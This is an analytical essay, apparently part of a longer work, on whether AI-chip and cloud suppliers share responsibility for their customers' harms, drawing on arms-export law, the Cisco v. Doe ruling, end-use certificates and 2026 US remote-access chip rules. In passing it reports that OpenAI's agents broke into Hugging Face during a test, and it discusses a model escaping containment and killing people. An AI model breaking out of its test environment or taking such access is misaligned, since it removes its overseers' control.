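The most persuasive reply is that the state has better intelligence. It may know from intercepted messages that a general plans to shell a city, or that he has been dismissed for wanting to. A company that has only newspaper reports should often defer to officials who know more. But it rarely sees their reasoning, so it can't tell whether they thought the risk was low or thought it was high and approved the sale for other reasons. The Working Group wants governments to publish information about these assessments.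 Until they do, a company that has read UN findings of unlawful air strikes and still defers is hoping that its government has secret evidence against those findings. The company may also know things that officials don't, particularly if its technicians work at the buyer's air bases.

Finally, companies complain that a careful firm will lose orders to a careless one. Baydas replies that due diligence attracts investors and employees, which seems optimistic when the lost order is worth billions. A company's largest customer is also usually its own government, so refusing a sale that the government favours could be expensive. These are good reasons to make due diligence compulsory for every arms company, as the Working Group recommends, but they don't justify a company ignoring what it knows in the meantime.

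### South Korea's paper on the role of industry

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty had a similar argument in 2023. South Korea, which held the presidency of their annual conference, drafted a paper on the role of industry. It suggested that the treaty gave companies good guidance on responsible conduct, and encouraged outreach to companies and the voluntary sharing of good practice. Austria, Ireland and Mexico argued in a rival draft paper that the Guiding Principles gave companies and states separate duties, and that neither set of duties could replace the other.

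An article in Just Security, an online law journal, attacked the Korean draft for relying on companies' goodwill, even though decades of voluntary promises had changed little. It proposed the simpler test of asking whether a company expects its customer to misuse the weapons and, if so, what the company has done to prevent it. For example, the contract could end further sales and impose heavy fines in case of misuse. By this test, a company could easily sell to Sweden, could sell to Ukraine with safeguards such as training, and could not sell to Russia.

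After pressure from other states and campaigners, the final Korean paper also covered due diligence. The conference's final report welcomed the Guiding Principles and "took note with appreciation" of the rival paper. The US National Rifle Association's *Arms Trade Treaty sets sights on global firearms industry* (2023) called this the groundwork for a new standard of liability and said "the attack against industry has begun". That alarm looks premature so far, since two years later the treaty's members were still discussing what a voluntary guide for companies might contain.

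### What the law enforces

The law requires arms exporters to get a licence when one is needed, but it seldom requires them to do much more about how foreign customers use their weapons. In 2022 the UN Working Group expected a planned European Union directive on due diligence to cover the arms sector. The version the EU adopted in 2024 leaves the sector out because export controls already regulate it, according to Baydas. The directive therefore reflects the companies' argument about licences.

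If the licence is supposed to protect the public, someone should be able to challenge it, but the UN Working Group describes how hard this can be. A French appeals court held that licensing decisions were part of foreign policy and exempt from review. Dutch and Spanish courts refused to hear human rights groups, ruling that the licences did not directly affect them. Courts in Britain and Belgium do hear such groups, with mixed results. British and Dutch judges have since left the final decision on F-35 parts for Israel to ministers.

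Victims and campaigners have therefore also taken legal action against the companies. In Italy, two campaign groups, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and Mwatana, filed a criminal complaint over an air strike that killed a family in Yemen. It named managers of the bomb maker RWM Italia and the officials who licensed its exports. In 2022 the same two groups and a French one, Sherpa, asked for a French criminal investigation of Dassault Aviation, Thales and MBDA France. In 2023 Yemenis sued Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and Raytheon in an American court, accusing them of aiding and abetting war crimes. Baydas insists that a valid licence does not protect a company from liability, but her examples are all complaints and lawsuits, and none is a judgment against a company.

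### Cisco v. Doe

In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) made such lawsuits much harder on 23 June 2026. The case is especially relevant to compute suppliers because it concerned computer networks rather than weapons.

The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese authorities outlawed in 1999, and relatives of followers. They alleged that Cisco, an American networking company, had designed and helped to build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that officials used to find, arrest and torture believers. According to the complaint, Cisco knew this was the purpose. The plaintiffs said the company had promised in its marketing in China to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong and had described the movement and its members as "viruses" in internal files, and that its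 engineers in California had kept upgrading the equipment. They sued in 2011, a district court dismissed the case in 2014 and an appeals court revived it in 2023. No trial had tested the claims, so the justices had to assume they were true.

Most of the claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court for wrongs that violate international law. The statute gives courts jurisdiction but doesn't list the wrongs it covers. In 2004 the Supreme Court left judges limited power to recognise new claims. It has now removed that power, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's main reasons, given for the majority, were that such cases almost always involve foreign policy and that Congress should create rights to sue, not judges. She reasoned that if judges cannot create a claim for torture under the statute, they cannot create one for helping with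 torture. The ruling leaves in place three old claims, over piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct.

One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows victims to sue anyone who "subjects" them to torture. The Court decided that this word doesn't cover people who help the torturer. Eight justices agreed with the result, though Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not accept all of the majority's reasoning.

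Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from both holdings, and Kagan and Jackson joined her on the older statute. She noted that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting these abuses. She argued that courts could consider foreign policy case by case, and that in this case Congress and the executive had already condemned the persecution, while China had filed no objection. The courts were not overrun either, since by 2022 people had brought only about 300 suits under the older statute in its whole history, and 52 had succeeded. On the torture statute, dissenting alone, she argued that a company that sets up a torture chamber "with all the necessary tools" has subjected the victims to torture even if somebody else uses the tools.

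Sotomayor's reply on foreign policy is convincing on these facts. The majority's point about Congress is harder to answer, at least for anyone who thinks elected legislators should decide when companies are liable for helping foreign governments. But the majority decided only that these plaintiffs had no claim that a federal court could hear. It did not find that Cisco had behaved properly, or that helping torturers is lawful under international law, so the case does not show that a company owes nothing to the people its customers harm.

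### Who is left to answer

Together, these rulings may leave a Yemeni whose relatives are killed by a licensed bomb with little recourse in court. If the bomb is French, a court may say that the licence is a matter for ministers. If it is American, the maker can no longer be sued under either statute for aiding and abetting unless Congress changes the law. Each court has a respectable reason for leaving the matter to ministers or Congress, but ministers approved the sale, and neither they nor Congress answer to voters in Yemen. The company's claim that the state is responsible would be easier to accept if victims could hold the state to account.

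In *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026), who advise companies as lawyers, warn that plaintiffs can still sue under other federal statutes, state law or foreign law. They also expect campaigners to turn to investors, sanctions and bad publicity.

The ruling matters less if an AI system causes an accident inside the United States. A lab that loses control of a model has probably not violated international law, so its victims would have been unlikely to succeed under the Alien Tort Statute even before the ruling. They could still sue the lab for negligence under state law and try to sue its suppliers. If a foreign government uses rented compute to persecute people, the ruling matters more. The cloud company's position would then resemble Cisco's, although renting out general-purpose machines is less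 damning than designing a system to track down religious believers.

### When nobody had to approve the sale

Nvidia usually needs no export licence to ship accelerators to a lab in Texas. No official has asked what the lab will do with them or whether it can contain what it builds. Nvidia can therefore say that the sale was legal, but not that the state made the decision.

A licence gives an arms company permission to sell, a second opinion on the buyer, and a minister who shares responsibility for the decision. A chip company selling at home has only the permission, so its excuse is weaker. It is reasonable for a seller to rely on the state because of the second opinion, which the chip company lacks. The chip company also can't appeal to the state's better intelligence if no official has used that intelligence to assess the sale.

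A supplier might reply that not requiring a licence is itself a political decision. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials can take up to a month to check a leading AI model for threats to national security before its developer releases it, but developers can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). He had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, 2026). On this view, if elected leaders have weighed the dangers and chosen light oversight, a chip company has no business imposing stricter controls.

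This deserves some weight, because a supplier that refused every lab would be substituting its own policy for the government's. But the government's decision not to inspect labs does not show that any particular lab is safe. The order also deals with release, and a lab can lose control of its systems earlier, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

People should be free to do what the law does not forbid, and a company needs to know the rules in advance. These are good reasons not to punish a supplier for a lawful sale, but they do not make the sale right. Lawmakers often have not caught up with a new danger, and those selling the product may hear about it first.

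A real licensing system for labs would give suppliers a much better defence. If inspectors had examined a lab's containment and approved its next training run, a cloud company could reasonably rely on them unless it knew something they didn't. Without such a system, the supplier has more to do, because its own due diligence may be the only outside check. The Guiding Principles apply to companies in every industry, so they cover a compute supplier even though it doesn't make weapons. The UN Working Group counts cloud services as part of the arms sector when customers may use them with weapons.

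In September 2026 Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

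The accord could still be useful to a supplier. If a lab's auditor finds that its containment is poor, and the supplier learns of this, the supplier has the second opinion it lacked. A lab that has publicly promised to accept an auditor will also find it awkward to tell a supplier that its safety is nobody else's business. But an auditor hired by the lab is no substitute for an official who can refuse permission, and the accord gives victims no right to sue. The reported terms concern how each company runs its own affairs, and none would stop Nvidia from shipping accelerators to a lab that ignores its auditor.

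## Export risk standards and unlikely catastrophes

A compute supplier that has to assess its own sales could borrow a standard from the arms trade. The main candidates are the rules in the Arms Trade Treaty and the "clear risk" test in European and British export criteria. Diplomats and officials wrote these with weapons like bombs and rifles in mind, which buyers misuse fairly often, killing a limited number of people each time. A disaster at a frontier lab might be very unlikely but kill far more people.

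### What Article 6 forbids

Article 6 of the treaty bans some transfers outright. A state may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its own obligations under other treaties, such as the convention against anti-personnel mines. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

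These bans cover transit and brokering as well as exports. No benefit can outweigh them, and *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Beijer, 2021) contrasts them with the treaty's other tests on this point. For example, a government that knows an army will fire shells at a refugee camp can't justify selling it those shells by arguing that the sale would strengthen an alliance.

Governments disagree about how much a state must know about a buyer's future crimes before it has to refuse an export. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* (Vestner, 2019) describes a restrictive reading, which requires actual knowledge of the crimes, and a broader one that also covers a state that should have known. The *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), from the Arms Trade Treaty Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, reports that most governments that answered a survey count reliable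 information available to them when they decide, and that some accept a duty to look for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, told the group that a state must refuse if it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the buyer would commit these crimes with the weapons. Other participants insisted on actual knowledge as a minimum. The ICRC's reading seems better, because an exporter can almost never be certain what an army will do next year, and a ban that required certainty would rarely apply.

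### The assessment under Article 7

If Article 6 doesn't forbid an export, the exporting state has to go through the steps in Article 7:

1. It assesses the potential that the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". It also assesses whether someone "could" use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian or human rights law, or an offence under its treaties on terrorism or organised crime.
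2. It considers measures that might reduce these risks.
3. It must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" of any of the harms remains.

In their commentary on the article, Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016), in *Export and Export Assessment*, argue that "would" implies a high probability, so suspicion is not enough. "Could" is much weaker, and they find the wording a little strange, since a buyer could misuse any weapon. A single serious violation is enough. The word "facilitate" widens the test further, to cover rifles that soldiers use to round up people whom they later execute by other means.

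The commentary also mostly rules out the replaceability argument. It cites the general rule on states that help other states break international law. Under that rule, help that contributes significantly to a violation can be unlawful even if the violation would have happened anyway.

Measures to reduce the risk include end-use certificates, checks after delivery, secure storage and training in the laws of war. Casey-Maslen and colleagues advise caution about these, because training may take years to change how an army behaves and the weapons may arrive long before that. If worrying information emerges after the exporting state has granted a licence, the treaty encourages the state to reassess but doesn't require it to.

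### Rival readings of "overriding"

Nobody has settled what makes a risk "overriding". During the negotiations, several states tried and failed to replace the word with "substantial" or a similar term. According to Casey-Maslen and colleagues, at least one influential state wanted to remain free to arm regimes under pressure, and in certain cases armed groups, despite the risk of misuse. Beijer says the treaty's ambiguities are deliberate because governments wanted to keep some flexibility.

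On one reading, a risk is overriding if the likely harm outweighs the export's benefits for peace and security. Vestner calls this the literal interpretation, and Beijer defends it. In a passage that Casey-Maslen and colleagues quote, Amnesty International similarly says the exporter must show that the sale would make a positive contribution and that the possible harms are not "so grave and likely as to override" it.

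The other approach sets a threshold of risk and ignores the benefits. New Zealand has declared that it will refuse any export with a "substantial" risk of the listed harms. Switzerland and Liechtenstein say they must refuse if a harm is more likely than not after any mitigation. EU members generally take "overriding" to mean roughly "clear". The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) defines an overriding risk as one that mitigation cannot substantially reduce or eliminate. Once a state has identified a clear or substantial risk of serious human rights violations, the clinic finds it hard to imagine any measure that would reduce it that much.

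Suppose a government is defending a town against a militia that intends to massacre the inhabitants, and there is a 40% chance that the government's soldiers will use imported rifles to murder prisoners. On the outweighing reading, an exporter may sell the rifles if they are likely to save many more people than the soldiers would murder. New Zealand would presumably refuse. Switzerland's declaration would not require a refusal, because the chance is below 50%. The Harvard clinic would ask whether anything could greatly reduce the danger to prisoners.

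Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote the commentary, has objected that the outweighing reading comes close to letting the end justify the means, which conflicts with the idea of human rights. His objection is a good reason to want a different treaty, but outweighing is still the better reading of this one, because a pure threshold would leave the reference to *contributing* to peace and security without effect. The commentary accepts that a threshold could still become the authoritative interpretation if enough states kept applying one. For now, Vestner finds that national rules mostly don't define a clear threshold, so much depends on the officials who apply them.

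### Clear risk, and the evidence for it

The clear-risk test for serious violations of international humanitarian law comes from the European Union's 2008 Common Position on arms exports. Britain applied the test as a member, as recorded in ICLR's law report *Regina (Campaign Against Arms Trade) v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019). It kept the test in its own criteria after leaving. A risk can be clear without being more likely than not. If there is good evidence of a 30% chance that pilots will bomb a market, most people would call that risk clear. When a risk is clear, officials may not approve the sale on the ground that its benefits outweigh the risk.

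The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) amended the EU's rules but kept the clear-risk threshold. The review emphasised cooperation between member states and preventing diversion, according to Baker McKenzie's *Council of the European Union publishes statement on EU export controls*.

A British case about Yemen shows what evidence an assessor has to consider. In December 2015 the government decided not to suspend licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged the decision in court, citing evidence of repeated Saudi breaches of the laws of war. It lost in 2017, but three appeal judges overturned that result in June 2019, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Sale of arms to Saudi Arabia held to be based on flawed* (2019) reports.

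The government had not tried to decide whether particular Saudi strikes in the past had broken the law, and the judges held that it had to at least try. According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barrister led the campaign's case, the judges found that the minister had not explained why officials made no such assessments, and that secret evidence indicated officials could make them and had done so in similar contexts. The judges also reasoned that without these assessments, nobody could tell how much weight to give to Saudi assurances. They sent the decision back to the minister because of how the government had reached it, and did not rule that the risk was clear.

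*Exporting Arms and Criterion 2c* (Baig, 2020) reports that the minister told Parliament in July 2020 that she had retaken the decisions. She had found some possible violations but considered them isolated incidents, and licensing resumed. The campaign sued again, and the High Court dismissed that claim in June 2023. The government therefore had to consider the evidence, but it could still approve sales after doing so. Even a finding of clear risk does not always stop exports. In 2024 ministers found such a risk for Israel but exempted parts for the F-35.

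### Two invented sales

An exporter is considering two orders. One is for guided bombs, which have a 60% chance of contributing to strikes that unlawfully kill 200 people. The other is for AI chips, which have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a billion people. Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths gives the *expected deaths*, the average toll if the same sale took place many times. The expected deaths are 120 for the bombs and 100,000 for the chips, more than 800 times as many.

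Suppose for now that the tests apply to chips, that the disaster would count as a violation, and that the exporter has already done what it can to reduce both risks. The results would be roughly these:

| Test | The bombs | The chips |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, as the ICRC reads it | Arguably refuse | Allow |
| "Substantial" risk (New Zealand) | Refuse | Probably allow |
| More likely than not (Switzerland) | Refuse | No duty to refuse |
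| "Clear" risk (EU and Britain) | Refuse | Probably allow |
| Harm outweighs benefit | Depends on the benefits | Depends on the benefits |

The threshold tests block the bombs but tend to allow the chips because they depend on how likely or evident a serious violation is, not on how much harm it would do. Under the Swiss standard, an exporter would have no duty to refuse even a sale with a 49% chance of killing a billion people. It could still refuse, since the treaty sets only a minimum.

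Judging exports by the likelihood of misuse is sensible for ordinary weapons. Most misuse of rifles and bombs falls within a limited range of severity, so officials can assess the risk mainly by how likely misuse is. Asking for clear evidence also protects buyers from refusals based on prejudice or vague suspicion.

The outweighing reading is the best able to stop the chip sale, even though it lets officials excuse a violation for the sake of a greater good. They would have to find a benefit large enough to outweigh 100,000 expected deaths. The Harvard clinic's definition could also stop the sale if read literally, since even a tiny risk may be impossible to reduce. But it would then stop nearly every other sale too, and the clinic presumably had larger risks in mind.

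On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, the bomb seller is more blameworthy than the chip seller because of its greater knowledge. It comes close to knowingly helping with a killing, while the chip seller takes a remote risk. Someone might defend the thresholds on this basis. But the Harvard clinic points out that Article 7 is meant to prevent future harm, not to assign fault, and the number of people at risk matters a great deal for prevention.

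Assessing one sale at a time also hides how small risks add up. If a supplier made 1,000 sales, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%. Every sale might pass the clear-risk test, although hardly anyone would accept the risk of the whole business. (If the sales all supplied the same lab, their risks might overlap, and the total would then be lower.)

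### Accidents

A disaster at an AI lab might not be a violation by anyone, since a model could escape and kill people without anyone intending it. Arms can also kill by accident. An army might store imported shells so badly that the depot explodes and flattens the surrounding streets. Casey-Maslen and colleagues take "use" to mean actions such as firing, launching or dropping a weapon. By that definition nobody has used the shells, and the deaths seem to fall outside Article 7's list of violations and offences.

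Article 7's reference to peace and security looks more promising because it is broad enough to cover an accident, but it requires too high a probability to stop an export over an unlikely one. The commentary gives a dictionary definition of security that includes protection from danger, and the Harvard clinic argues that "peace and security" covers human welfare. A billion deaths would undermine security on any definition. However, this part of Article 7 uses the word "would", which requires a high probability of harm.

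Human rights law might cover a reckless lab indirectly. The clinic explains that a state can violate this law by failing to take proper care to protect people from private actors, so a government that ignored the lab might commit a violation of its own. But a supplier that had to prove this before refusing a sale would be investigating the government instead of the lab. The supplier would do better to rewrite the test to cover serious harm to outsiders, whether or not anyone intends it. The test needs less rewriting to cover deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who used a rented model to plan a bombing could be committing one of the offences on the list.

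### Weighing severity against likelihood

The most obvious way to repair the thresholds is to lower the required probability as the possible harm grows. This idea has some precedent in discussions of the treaty. A July 2010 summary of the negotiations mentioned both the degree of risk and the extent of its impact, and Amnesty's phrase "so grave and likely" allows for both.

An exporter could refuse any sale with more than ten expected deaths. A sale that might kill 200 people would then need a risk of 5% or less, and one that might kill a billion would need a risk of no more than 1 in 100 million. A chip sale with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people would fail, because it has 100,000 expected deaths. But the rule should count benefits too. If the chips also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a treatment that saved 200 million lives, the sale would save 200,000 people on average,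 twice as many as it would kill. An assessor who judged the disaster ten times more likely, or the treatment ten times less likely, would find that the sale kills more people on average than it saves.

The most serious objection is that, because of this sensitivity, tiny guessed probabilities could forbid almost anything. Someone could claim that a delivery of office printers has a 1 in 100 million chance of starting a chain of events that kills everyone. With about eight billion people, that makes 80 expected deaths, eight times the limit. Nobody can prove the claim false. Someone else could say the same about *refusing* to deliver the printers, and the exporter would then have no permissible option.

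The figure for the chips is no more credible than the one for the printers unless evidence supports it. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths would fall from 100,000 to 100, fewer than for the bombs. The two sales have the same number of expected deaths when the chance of the disaster is about 1 in 8.3 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the risk of something that has never happened that precisely.

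One answer is to break the estimate into steps and ask for evidence for each. The 1 in 10,000 might be the product of a 1 in 10 chance that the lab's agents escape from a test, a 1 in 100 chance that they then acquire the means to kill on such a scale, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody stops them in time. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about the first step. Nobody can offer similar evidence for the printers. Casey-Maslen and colleagues argue similarly about threats to peace and security, saying that even a firm conviction is not enough without evidence.

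The Saudi ruling is a useful model for AI suppliers. The British government lost that case in 2019 because it had not tried to assess past Saudi air strikes. A lab's past containment failures are the closest equivalent to those strikes, and its assurances are hard to evaluate until somebody has examined those failures. A supplier that said they were too uncertain to assess would be in the same position as the British government.

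Still, the middle step remains largely a matter of judgement. If one expert put its probability at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths would range from a million down to 1,000. Even the lower figure is about eight times the toll from the bombs, so the two experts could still agree on which sale was more dangerous, though they might not if their estimates were further apart.

### The duty to prevent genocide

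International law already requires states to act against the gravest crimes before they are certain those crimes will occur. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The court held that this duty arises once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A state can be complicit, however, only if it is at least aware that genocide is under way or about to happen. The Arms Trade Treaty Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation applies the judgment to weapons, saying that a state must halt transfers once it should be aware of a serious risk that genocide will occur and that the arms will be used in it.

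This supports the idea that a graver harm can trigger a duty at a lower probability, but it probably doesn't lower the threshold enough to block the chip sales. Serbia had close ties to the forces around Srebrenica and plenty of warning about what they might do. No court has suggested that a 1 in 10,000 chance of genocide would be a serious risk.

Other parts of the judgment are more useful to a supplier. Ignorance does not excuse a state that should have known of the risk. How much a state must do depends largely on how much it can influence the people who might commit genocide, which suggests that a lab's main cloud provider should do more than a company that sells it a few servers. However, the court also held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. A supplier can't sensibly adopt that part of the rule, because holding someone responsible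 after a billion deaths would be too late to prevent them.

### Precaution

Under a principle of environmental law that governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

A stronger version of the principle would forbid a sale until the seller proved it safe. No one could prove that a training run had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of disaster, so this version would stop frontier AI. Some people would welcome that, but nobody can prove that refusing a sale is safe either. Refusing chips might delay a cure or leave a careful lab unable to find flaws in widely used software.

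The weaker version, which is closer to what governments agreed in Rio, is more helpful because it doesn't depend on an exact estimate. Suppose the lab could halve the risk by spending $10 million on better isolation for its experiments. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, this would save 50,000 lives on average, at $200 each. If that estimate is a thousand times too high, it would save 50 lives at $200,000 each, which is still far less than American regulators are usually willing to spend to save a life. The supplier can ask for better isolation without deciding which estimate is right.

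Article 7 requires states to consider mitigation before they decide whether to refuse an export. This can become an excuse for approving the sale of the bombs, because the pilots may fly their missions before the training has any effect. A chip supplier may be able to avoid this problem by delivering nothing until the lab has installed the isolation.

Even with cheap precautions, the supplier would still have to decide whether the sale should go ahead. Halving the original risk would leave 50,000 expected deaths, over 400 times as many as from the bombs, and the supplier would have to weigh them against the benefits using whatever evidence it had. The customer's response to the precautions would at least be part of that evidence, since a lab that turns down a $10 million precaution is unlikely to accept a more expensive one later.

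## End-use certificates and checks after delivery

If a lab agrees to install better isolation, its supplier needs a way to check whether it does. Arms exporters have the same problem, and they rely mainly on end-use certificates and, less often, on inspections after delivery.

### What the buyer signs

Suppose a foreign interior ministry orders 2,000 rifles. Forms differ from country to country, but the certificate would usually cover most of these items:

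- The parties: the exporter, the buyer, the end user and any agents, with their addresses.
- The goods: the model, quantity and value, often with a contract number.
- The destination: the country where the rifles will stay, and sometimes the depot.
- The end use: for example, equipping the border police.
- Forbidden uses: the British form, for instance, rules out any use connected with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
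- Re-export: a promise not to pass the rifles to anyone else, or to ask the exporting government first.
- Inspection: consent to visits by the exporting government, which only some countries demand.
- The signature: the signatory's name and position, the date and an official stamp.

If the buyer is a ministry, an official with the authority to commit it signs the end-use certificate. If the buyer is a private dealer, a director can sign, but many exporting states also want the dealer's government to endorse the certificate.

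The exporter then has to confirm that the certificate is genuine. It can compare the signature and stamp with earlier ones, and call the ministry on a number it found itself instead of the one on the letterhead. Licensing officials can ask their embassy to check with the ministry in person. Some governments make forgery harder by numbering their forms or printing them on security paper.

These steps catch forgeries, but a genuine certificate can still contain a lie. In March 1999 Ukraine sent 68 tonnes of weapons and ammunition to Burkina Faso, whose authorities had provided a certificate, with a real signature, stating that the country's defence ministry would be the only user. UN investigators later concluded that the cargo had been flown on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo.

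### What the treaty says about diversion

Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty deals with diversion, though the treaty never defines the word. The exporting state must try to prevent diversion by assessing the risk and considering ways to reduce it. The article suggests examining everyone involved in the deal, asking for more documents or assurances, or refusing the export. Importing and transit states must cooperate. A state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, which may include warning other states and opening an investigation.

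Article 11 imposes looser duties than Articles 6 and 7. It sets no level of risk at which a state has to refuse a transfer, and it applies to complete weapons but not to ammunition or parts. Ammunition is also the hardest to track, because an empty crate doesn't show whether soldiers fired the bullets or sold them.

### Inspections

The US State Department checks on commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. Embassy staff may visit a buyer before the department grants a licence, before the goods leave, or after they arrive. They ask whether the buyer exists, whether it ordered the goods and whether it still has them. The department makes a few hundred checks a year, against more than 20,000 licence applications. A sizeable minority of the checks have unfavourable results, but officials pick the cases that look risky, so the proportion is a poor guide to exports in general.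 An unfavourable result can lead the department to refuse a licence and put the buyer on a watch list.

Germany inspects far fewer deliveries. It concentrates on small arms sold to countries outside the EU and NATO, and buyers must agree to a possible visit when they sign the certificate. German officials made their first such visit, to India, in 2017.

A few inspections can still be effective if the inspectors choose what to look at. Suppose the ministry has secretly sold 100 of its 2,000 rifles. Inspectors who ask to see 50 rifles, picked at random by serial number, have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one missing. They will find nothing if the ministry picks the 50. The same method would work for 2,000 accelerators in a data centre.

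These inspections have limits, however. Inspectors who find a rifle in its rack know that the police have not sold it, but they cannot tell whether the police have ever fired it at a crowd.

### When the buyer breaks its promise

How well an end-use certificate works depends on the consequences of breaking it. In 2005 Switzerland learned that the United Arab Emirates had given Morocco 40 howitzers bought from the Swiss army. In 2012 Swiss hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war. The Emirates had bought them in 2003 and passed some on to Jordan the next year, despite promising not to. Switzerland suspended arms exports to the Emirates over the grenades but soon resumed them, so the Emirates lost little by breaking their promise. The episode did some good, because Switzerland also began to require some buyers to accept inspections.

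The Emirates were a valuable customer, and exporters are often reluctant to punish such customers. A private buyer may also have a lot to gain from cheating. Suppose a cloud company could make $20 million by secretly reselling its servers and has a 10% chance of being caught. If it would keep the profit either way, the penalty must cost it more than $200 million to make reselling unprofitable on average. A six-month ban on buying more servers might cost it far less.

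American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over the smuggling of AI chips. They charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro over about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers that allegedly went to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The threat of prison gives individuals a reason not to smuggle, provided that prosecutors can reach them.

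### The American rules of November 2026

A Chinese lab that can rent chips doesn't need to smuggle them. An inspector could find every accelerator in a Malaysian data centre where it should be while a company in Beijing used all of them over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers such companies' foreign subsidiaries. Officials decide on applications case by case.

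The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The threshold is low compared with the hundreds of thousands of accelerators that frontier labs rent. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work between linked data centres, because the rule adds those together.

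An exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The exporter has to find out how the data centre vets its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use until it resolves the doubt, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity also counts culpable ignorance as knowledge, and the law gives suppliers a practical reason to ask.

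The duties continue after delivery. A data centre that later starts selling that much computing to a restricted company needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing. The notice reverses the roles in an end-use certificate, because the seller states the limits on use and the buyer doesn't have to promise anything. Katten therefore advises data centres to ban restricted use and resale in their own contracts.

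Data centres already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the data centres' contracts may not entitle them to the information they need, because the restricted company may be a customer's customer.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report them every month.

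The legal basis for controlling rented computing is open to challenge. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it needed one. The bureau now calls the control "a logical extension" of its existing ones. That is persuasive as policy, since banning chip sales to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chips, but it doesn't settle whether Congress has given the bureau the power.

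### Megaspeed

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. It also listed six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any goods under American export control, which officials will normally refuse.

Investigators had suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed was diverting AI chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month, according to an official statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The government took another 17 months to blacklist it. Nvidia could therefore cut off a customer without waiting for an official ban, though it did so only after investigators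 had asked for its sales records.

The listing is based on a risk of diversion, not on a finding that Megaspeed diverted anything. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

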